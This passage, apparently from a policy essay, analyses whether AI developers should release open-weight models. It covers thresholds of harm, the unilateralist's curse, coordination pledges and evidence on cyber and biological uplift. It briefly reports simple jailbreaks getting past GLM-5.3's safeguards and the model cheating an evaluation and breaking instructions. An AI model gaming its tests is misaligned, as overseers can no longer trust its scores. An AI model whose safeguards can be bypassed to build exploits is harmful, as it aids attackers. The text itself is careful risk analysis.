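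Alexander makes the same argument about biological terrorism, with less confidence. Most such terrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects even that to cause a panic and a ban. He admits that accepting such deaths sounds callous, but he thinks campaigning against open weights now would fail and use up all the campaigners' influence, while open weights might help ordinary people stay independent of large companies.

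Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the twofold and thousandfold stages. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. Suppose terrorists make attempts at random times, averaging one every two years. If AI's effect doubles every three months, the interval lasts 27 months, and the chance of at least one attempt is about two in three. If it doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months, and the chance is 31%.

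Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts rose to two a year, the chance of a warning within those nine months would be 78%. He also thinks that hacking alone will alarm governments enough. That is plausible, but a government alarmed by hacking might improve network security without addressing biological risks.

The third premise also depends on how harm grows with the number of releases. If harm rises gradually, early releases will cause small incidents that people can learn from. If there is a sharp threshold at ten releases, the first nine do no serious harm, so people have nothing to react to until the tenth.

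A further objection is that governments can't recall published weights once the warning comes. A ban would stop later releases, at least in countries that enforced it, but the models that caused the alarm would remain in circulation, as would any published while legislators debated. Suppose the warning comes when AI has made attacks twice as effective, and a worldwide ban follows six months later. If that multiplier doubles every three months, the best public model at the time of the ban will make attacks 8 times as effective. If it doubles every month, the best public model will make them 128 times as effective.

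Alexander partly answers this by observing that people who have a model's weights can use it but lack the resources to turn it into a better frontier model. The danger from open models would therefore grow much more slowly after a ban. Seger, in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, adds that people often overstate how hard it is to recall a released model, since removing it from the main download sites would stop most casual misusers. Neither point does much to address the threat from a few determined terrorists, who need only one copy of a model that is already dangerous enough. So waiting is a more reasonable policy for common crimes than for rare catastrophes.

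Alexander's advice is also meant for campaigners, whose influence is limited. A developer can withhold its own model without using up that influence. So even if he is right that nobody should press for a ban yet, it doesn't follow that a developer may release its model.

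## When developers decide separately

When developers publish one at a time, several of the views support roughly the same policy of publishing while few comparable models are out and stopping well before the danger point. Act consequentialists reach it by estimating the chance of triggering the harm, and Kantians by adopting a maxim with a limit. But a developer can follow this policy only if it knows how many comparable models are out or soon will be.

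### Twelve decisions on the same day

Suppose each release does 20 units of good, nine releases are safe, and the tenth triggers 1,000 units of harm. Twelve developers have to decide on the same day, before any comparable model is public. The best possible total is 180 units, which requires nine to publish and three to hold back. But the twelve are in identical positions, so none can work out which group it belongs to.

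They could each decide at random.

| Chance that each publishes | Average number of releases | Chance of ten or more | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | below 0.01% | 60 |
| 48% | 5.8 | 1.4% | 102 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.9% | 101 |
| 75% | 9 | 39% | −211 |
| 100% | 12 | 100% | −760 |

If each developer releases with a probability of 75%, the average number of releases equals the safe number, but there is a 39% chance of exceeding it. The best probability is about 48%, which gives an expected total of 102. If the developers could take turns, the total would be 180.

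The coin-toss numbers also apply when each developer has already decided and its rivals can only guess its choice. If a developer gives each of its eleven rivals an even chance of publishing, there is a 2.7% chance that exactly nine of them will. Its own release would then do 27 units of expected harm and 20 units of good, so it should hold back. If all twelve reason this way, nobody publishes, and each has overestimated how likely the others were to publish.

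Developers could realistically make their decisions at nearly the same time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models AI releases as a race to get ahead of rivals, reports that the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. A company that needs more than a week for testing and approval has to start that work before it can see what the others will do. Announcing release dates in advance would help, because a company that learned that nine others had set firm dates could still cancel its own release.

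### Who gets the nine places

If only the first nine developers to finish may publish, each has a reason to hurry. Suppose all twelve developers plan to spend ten weeks on testing, which gives each a 75% chance of a place among the nine. A developer that tests for only eight weeks is sure of a place. Once the others do the same, the chance is 75% again and every model has had less testing. A rule that compares each model with the best public one, as DeepSeek's policy does, instead gives developers a reason to wait, because a company may qualify for a lighter tier once a rival publishes something stronger.

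The developers could instead hold a lottery, or give the places to the most beneficial or the safest models. In a smaller example, four developers compete for two places, and a dangerous flaw that testing missed would do 500 units of harm.

| Developer | Ready in | Good done | Chance of a dangerous flaw | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 1 | 30 | 5% | 5 |
| B | Week 2 | 20 | 2% | 10 |
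| C | Week 3 | 60 | 11% | 5 |
| D | Week 4 | 40 | 4% | 20 |

Allocating the places by order of arrival selects A and B, for an expected total of 15. A lottery yields 20 on average. Choosing the most beneficial models (C and D) yields 25, and choosing the safest (B and D) yields 30. If a flaw did only 300 units of harm, the most beneficial pair would yield 55 and the safest pair 42. Order of arrival does worst in both cases, but only because the earliest models in the example are poor, as they may be if their developers hurried.

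A lottery treats companies equally and removes the reason to hurry. It must give one ticket to each developer rather than each model, or a company could enter five near-copies of one model. Models are hard to rank by benefit because the benefit of each depends on which others get places. For example, nine excellent models might all serve English-speaking programmers, while a weaker tenth would serve a language that the others handle badly.

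*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the context of use. If developers competed for places on that basis, they would have a reason to test more, but the places might go to models that are safe because they can't do much.

Only order of arrival works without an organiser. The other methods need someone to run the lottery or compare the models, and to stop the developers who lose from publishing, which probably requires legal limits. A developer acting alone can at most hold back its model when it believes that nine others have a better claim, and few companies believe this.

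### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may also disagree about whether one more release would be good or bad. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one person to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can bring about a result that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides. The problem is worse if nobody can undo the result.

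In their model, each developer wants to publish only if the release would be good for the world. Each developer's estimate of the release's value is the true value plus a random error, so the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer judges the release good if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 1 − 0.84^*N*. This chance is 58% with five developers, 82% with ten and 93% with fifteen.

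This can happen even if no developer is selfish or biased. The average of their estimates will probably be close to the truth, but the developer with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest estimate gets further from the truth as more developers join. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

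The curse applies directly to saturation, where the first release does nearly all the harm, and to a tenth release when nine models are already out. It doesn't explain the central case, in which the fifteen developers caused the harm without misjudging their own models. If ten of the fifteen had to make that mistake independently, the chance would be about 1 in 70,000. Real errors may not be independent, though, since developers who rely on the same flawed test will make the same mistake.

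### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Developers can reduce the danger by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone releases a model. Bostrom and colleagues warn that some information is dangerous to share, which could include a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon. People also often disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

A developer that can't consult its rivals can still adjust its own judgment. Its decision changes the outcome only if no other developer publishes, so it should estimate the release's value assuming that its own initial estimate is the highest. In one version of the model, true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and four developers do best if each publishes only when its initial estimate is above 1. This policy lowers the chance that anyone publishes a release worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 is still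 published 94% of the time.

The developers could also keep their own opinions but act on a majority vote. A vote among five developers would approve a release worth −1 only 3% of the time and a release worth +1 97% of the time. If the five decided separately, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them published the release worth −1. Where nobody can organise a vote, a developer could choose to publish only if it thinks a majority would approve.

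There is a precedent for deferring. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference the following year.

It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought it dangerous, as well as everyone else the decision affects. A vote among open-weight developers would have both faults. Companies also watch one another, and if they vote as their rivals do, ten votes may contain little more information than one. According to Quartz (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights only after others had.

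### When deference blocks a good release

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had always deferred to such majorities.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people already face plenty of pressure not to act alone, such as loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters. In its view, a general principle of deference would slow progress further, so anyone who wants to stop an act should point to the specific harm it would do. One commenter suggested a compromise in which people think for themselves but act jointly.

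Another commenter noted that the model assumes everyone is trying to promote the common good, which may not have been true of Ellsberg's colleagues. It may not be true of AI companies either. Quartz reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business, which Amodei denied. If most of the voters sell closed models, they may reject a good open release to protect their profits.

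The curse can also work in reverse when a plan needs everyone to take part, because the most pessimistic person then decides whether it succeeds. Suppose that preventing concentrated control of AI takes four independent open developers and only four are able to publish. If publishing is worth +1 and each developer has an 84% chance of seeing that it is good, all four will publish only about half the time.

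Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often manage the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually send it to the next stage of testing, because later trials are meant to catch those side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he expected future AI to combine all three.

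Once a model's weights are openly released, no one can withdraw the model if a later trial shows it is dangerous. The case for deferring is therefore strong when a release might be catastrophic, but much weaker when the worst likely result is more spam.

### "I will hold back if the others do"

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a July 2026 Axios article, describes a growing belief among leading AI developers that progress may have to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stop than if both go ahead.

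Suppose two companies can each earn 30 units of profit by publishing a model, but each published model costs both companies 25 units through lost public trust and stricter laws. A company that publishes alone gains 5. If its rival has already published, publishing too reduces its loss from 25 to 20. Both therefore publish, and each loses 20. If each instead makes a binding commitment to hold back if, and only if, the other does, neither can publish alone to gain 5, and the only possible outcomes are 0 each or −20 each.

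Game theorists study such commitments with computer programs that can read one another's code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) develops the theory for agents that base their behaviour on information about one another, and uses it to explain how they can cooperate where classical theory predicts they won't. A company's intentions are much harder to determine than a program's code, because its managers can overrule a policy soon after publishing it.

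Some developer also has to be the first to hold back. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a coordinated work stoppage that would begin by asking employees of AI companies which version of a conditional pledge they would sign publicly. Developers could use a similar pledge for releases. If it took effect only once twelve of fifteen had signed, signing would not commit any developer to holding back alone.

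A promise not to publish a model's weights is easier to check than a promise not to develop the model, since everyone can see a release. But nobody can recall the weights after a release, so the other developers would need several weeks' notice. They would also need outside tests to establish which models are comparable, and a rule for models that a subsidiary publishes or that somebody leaks.

Some of what this requires already exists. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic committed, without waiting for other companies, to working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that OpenAI has said it will match the commitment. Evaluators with that much access could also confirm that a company had no release planned.

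Developers can also change their commitments. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, an Axios article from March 2026, reports that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay developing or releasing a potentially catastrophic model. A developer that relies on a rival's promise therefore also needs to be told if that promise changes.

Competition law is another obstacle, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Regulators have reason to be wary, because an agreement to hold back releases could raise profits even if it did nothing for safety. In the release race modelled in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, companies that maximise their joint profit release less often than competing companies, while a planner acting for society would release more often.

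Companies sometimes slow down on their own. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. But a company loses much less by delaying for a few weeks or months than by giving up a release, so these cases don't show that a company would withhold a model permanently while its rivals released theirs.

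### One developer outside the agreement

Suppose fourteen of the fifteen developers hold back and one publishes. The table applies the five patterns of harm introduced at the beginning to this case, with the threshold in the second row changed to ten.

| Pattern | Harm if all fifteen publish | Harm if only the outsider publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal additions | 30 | 2 |
| Threshold at ten | 10 | 0 |
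| Growing additions | 105 | 0 |
| Saturation | about 10 | 9 |
| Reversed threshold at five | 0 | 10 |

In the first three rows, the agreement prevents all or nearly all of the harm despite the outsider. Under saturation it prevents almost none, and with a reversed threshold the agreement itself causes the harm.

The wording of the commitment also matters. If each of the fourteen promises to hold back only if all the other developers do, a single outsider frees them from the promise, as it would under the retaliation maxim. With a threshold of ten, only six developers need to hold back, so each could promise to do so if at least five others did.

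A harmless outsider can still weaken the agreement by taking the users the members give up. The more companies hold back, the more an outsider gains, which tempts members to leave. With a threshold of ten, the agreement can survive eight departures but not nine, because the outsider's model also counts. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case where five nations vote on a project to cool the climate and one intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be fair to deny that nation a vote. Developers could likewise give an outsider no say in who gets the remaining places, but they would still have to count its model.

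Even under saturation, an agreement may delay the harm until the outsider publishes. Whether the delay helps depends on who has to wait, as Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* When a company withholds a model, skilled attackers may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through its outputs or use a comparable foreign release. Many defenders have fewer options. At the rates Commey assumes, skilled attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. The chance of finding one within a year is 61% for a skilled attacker and 50% for a defender.

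Suppose another outsider starts publishing comparable AI models, one every two years on average. In Commey's model, the average wait falls to 0.69 years for skilled attackers and 0.83 years for defenders. Defenders gain more time than skilled attackers, but casual criminals, who had almost no other source, now get the AI model too. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish whenever skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Misuse by casual criminals, or an irreversible loss, may still make it better to hold back.

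## What is known about the risk each release adds

The rates in Commey's model are assumptions, and so are the thresholds and units of harm in the earlier examples. To replace them with facts, a developer would need to know how capable open-weight models are, how much they help people do harm, and whether one more comparable model makes the harm worse. Evidence about capability answers only the first question, though people often use it to settle all three. A model can do well on a hacking test without anyone using it to hack, and a test of one model can't show what happens when there are ten.

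### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka measured it with an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had come out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so these figures show no steady trend. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and companies may have had private models at the same level earlier.

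The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months since January. Mozilla estimated a similar gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Real targets are more like private tests, so public benchmarks may make open models look more dangerous than they are.

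The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models on cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to a novice with a technical background and some to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

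AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. One test is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders who respond to an attack.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a short gap in hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The latest cyber figure, which covers GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026. Epoch AI based the figure on an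 index it built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct an *exploit*, a working attack that uses a software flaw.

| Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
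| GLM-5.2 (June) | A long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Mostly building exploits | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

AISI's measured gap in cyber ability has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for open models released from January to September 2025. It is less clear whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other abilities, or further from it. GLM-5.2 was closer in short hacking tasks than in general ability, but Epoch's indexes show open models further behind in cybersecurity. This difference may be partly due to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026 that Epoch placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability.

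AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. A developer cannot learn from any of these measurements how dangerous its model is in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

AISI did not settle whether open models would match Mythos Preview's leap in capability. Anthropic had restricted that model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August.

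On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. In the tests behind this comparison, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders can use it too.

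Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the study presents a rival's free model as unsafe and Anthropic's paid models as safe. But evaluators without that interest also rate GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security evaluator Irregular found the model could carry out some multistage attacks. Irregular also caught it breaking its instructions in a separate evaluation, which is a reason to check how it got its scores.

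Z.ai had defended the release in August. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company argued advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source software developers, not only to a few companies with closed models. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, though only the training is part of the weights.

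Mozilla often publishes the code that fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, so that just visiting a web page would have let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

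Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials, so a beginner shouldn't expect to succeed for $1,000. They also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, and all of them failed. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, reports that in Anthropic's tests Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. If both reports are right, success depends heavily on how the testers set up the task.

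These studies are good evidence that an open model can do something dangerous. They are also some evidence of marginal risk, because the best closed models with comparable ability had much stronger safeguards. They do not establish how many more people suffer attacks as a result.

### Recorded misuse

Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

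By the end of the month Lambert was less comfortable. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of newly disclosed software flaws that some people took as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Companies were struggling to fix the flaws in time, although Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

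Black October provides little evidence about open weights in particular. One of its most serious flaws was in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Security researchers had reported PHP flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). As of 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

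The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A company that runs a closed model can examine suspicious accounts and publish what it finds. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer leaves no account to examine, and the victim usually sees only the attack, not the model that helped write it. Investigators might therefore attribute no attacks to the model even if such attacks were common. Lambert's observation does count against the prediction that releasing a model of this kind would immediately cause an unmistakable disaster.

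Open models also add to the risk of misuse other than cyberattacks. In 2024, long before any open model could attack a browser, Stanford HAI found that open models added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without consent.

### What a laboratory trial found

In biology, models that score well on tests may be much less helpful in practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss tested models on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

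Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of ability helps novices in a real laboratory. In their randomised trial of 153 people, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence about harm than any benchmark, since it measures what people manage to do. But its finding of no significant difference doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Suppose 5 of 76 people without AI completed the work and 10 of 77 with AI did. The success rate would be almost twice as high with AI, yet a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. When few people succeed in either group, a trial of 153 people can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

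The trial tested models from mid-2025. On Raschka's index, the best open model of December 2026 matches a closed model from September 2026, which is more than a year newer than any model the novices used. The result is therefore reassuring about older open models but doesn't show what current ones can do. A threat also depends on who the attacker is, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* criticises evaluations that don't specify this. A trial with novices doesn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist or an organised group with money and time.

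### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster, so an ordinary year might have none. The reasoning has four main steps:

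1. The models can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use these weapons.
2. If developers kept such models closed, good safeguards would prevent most of the misuse.
3. Publishing the weights raises the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year.
4. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people.

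An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size alone would take an increase of about 0.33 points. Some of the difference may come from worse pandemics, because Greenblatt expects a few extreme events to account for much of the harm. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have. The total is a rough judgment about scale, which he calls quite uncertain.

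The estimate depends mostly on the third step. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would give 3,000 deaths a year, and an increase of 1 point would give 300,000. No benchmark can measure this increase directly, because it depends on how many at least slightly competent people want to cause a pandemic, how many would try, and how much more often they would succeed with a model's help. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods already available to them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers lowers the risk substantially, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this small.

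On the first step, Greenblatt thought it quite plausible, perhaps 35% likely for OpenAI's o3, that a leading model of mid-2025 had already passed the level he was worried about. Hong and colleagues' trial makes that less likely, but doesn't show that later models haven't passed it. The second step would also fail if the safeguards on closed models were weak, because attackers could then get the same help without open weights, and publication would add fewer deaths.

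Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. Yet he concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI systems taking over from humans at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce this danger by helping outside researchers study AI and making the public more aware of it. He still wouldn't campaign for these releases, and says a company that made one on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

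Another reader questioned the benefit because they had found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models, and the researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide much of the research benefit by releasing small models and keeping the dangerous ones closed. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate of deaths but not his estimate of the benefits should reach the opposite conclusion about release.

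### Whether one more comparable model adds anything

Greenblatt compares a world with such open models to a world with none, so his estimate of 100,000 deaths is a total for the whole group. Dividing it by ten because ten models exist would be a mistake, since the first might account for nearly all of the deaths and the tenth for almost none. The cyber tests have a similar limit, because AISI, CAISI and Epoch scored models one at a time.

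The central case is realistic in assuming that several developers have models of about the same ability, since comparable open models exist side by side. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, closed models held the first four places on another Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk...* (2026) reports that the top eight were all closed by mid-October.

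However, a new open model often does more than duplicate existing ones. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks and that its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. When harm follows a release like this, the model's greater capability is a better explanation than the larger number of models available.

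A release can add risk by making attacks cheaper even when it doesn't increase capability, so comparing models' scores alone is not enough. AISI estimated that a long attack run of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was weaker on the long attack but matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. For the price of one run with GLM-5.2, an attacker could make 38 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86%.

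Low prices also attract users. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were worried in June that GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper and more accessible. A month later, one software executive said that the use of open weights had surged because the leading closed models were too expensive, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most of these users are ordinary businesses. The number of models matters only if each new one brings in criminals who wouldn't have used the last, and a general rise in use doesn't show that. Similarly, Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards are circulating online, but a criminal who already has one gains little from a second.

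In the Firefox attacks, one model was enough to compromise all six versions, which suggests *saturation*, meaning that the first release does most of the harm. A second model of equal ability and price would help an attacker only if it found flaws that the first one missed. An experiment could measure this by comparing ten attempts with one model to one attempt with each of ten models. If the single model finds 40 flaws and the ten models find 42 between them, the number of models hardly matters. If the ten find 70, each new release helps attackers find flaws that they would miss by running an old model again.

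The best reason to expect a threshold in cybersecurity is that defenders have limited time. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built an exploit in less than two days, and Lambert's account of October describes emergency teams already under strain. Enough simultaneous attacks could overwhelm them, but ten models in the hands of the same criminals needn't produce more attacks than one. The current evidence on cyberattacks therefore suggests that risk saturates among models of similar ability and price, then jumps whenever a much stronger or cheaper one appears. The central case fits better where defenders have to deal with each model separately, as the website did with its forged-review detectors.

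The case for saturation is stronger for biological weapons, though it rests more on reasoning than on data. Few people want to start a pandemic, and any of them who can use a model needs only one copy. Once one sufficiently helpful model is public, similar models add little risk unless they are easier to use.

The number of developers could still matter before that point because of the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten developers has an independent 3% chance of wrongly believing its model is below the dangerous level, the chance that at least one publishes a dangerous model is about 26%.

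## What would make a release safe

Even a developer that tests its model without error has to decide what "safe" means. It could use any of four standards:

1. *Safe alone*: the release would cause no serious harm if no other developer published a comparable model.
2. *Safe given what is public*: the release adds little to the risk from existing models and tools.
3. *Safe if everyone did the same*: the total risk would be acceptable if every developer with a comparable model published it.
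4. *Safe within a total limit*: the risk from all public models, including this one, stays below a fixed ceiling.

Suppose fifteen developers have comparable models, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster. Society accepts a total increase of one point and considers a single release low-risk if it adds no more than 0.2 points. The last row of the table describes a separate case. The only public model adds 0.5 points, and all fifteen developers have exact copies of it, which add no further risk.

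| Release | Alone | Given what is public | If all fifteen publish | Within the total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 0.1, safe | 0.1, safe | 1.5, unsafe | 0.3, safe |
| Eleventh model | 0.1, safe | 0.1, safe | 1.5, unsafe | 1.1, unsafe |
| Copy of a public model | 0.5, unsafe | 0, safe | 0.5, safe | 0.5, safe |

The eleventh model passes the two standards that developers can most easily test, yet it pushes the total over the limit. The third model fails only the third standard, for the same reason that Kant's test ruled out harmless early releases. If "the same" in that standard means "publish while the total is below the limit", the third model passes and the last two standards agree. The first standard can also be too strict, as the copy shows.

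### A limit on total risk

If each model adds 0.1 points of risk, ten models use up the limit. Nobody can recall published weights, so an eleventh could be released only after better defences had reduced the risk from the first ten. One added point a year amounts to a 9.6% chance of disaster over ten years. If the disaster were a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, one point would mean 300,000 expected deaths a year. A sensible limit would therefore depend on the kind of harm, and for a pandemic it would be far below one point.

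Nobody sets such a limit today. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models exist yet. Developers are badly placed to set one because they profit from a high limit while other people bear most of the risk. Government safety institutes could estimate how much risk each release adds, but how much to accept is a political decision. Governments would have to make that decision together, because people can download a model in any country. If five governments each allowed their own developers one point of added risk, everyone would face up to five points.

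The arithmetic changes if risks interact. Suppose people can combine models, and each pair adds another 0.02 points. Six models then add 0.6 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.9 points, and seven add 0.7 + 21 × 0.02 = 1.12, so only six fit within the limit. The seventh model adds 0.22 points, but would have added only 0.1 if released first.

If the models' risks overlap instead, more releases fit within the limit. If the first release adds 0.1 points of risk and each later one adds 90% as much as the one before, the total approaches one point but never reaches it, so any number of releases fits. The evidence on cyberattacks suggests this kind of overlap among models of similar ability and price. Whoever enforced the limit would therefore have to estimate how much risk each model added to that of the models already public, rather than assign each a fixed share.

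### Filtering the training data

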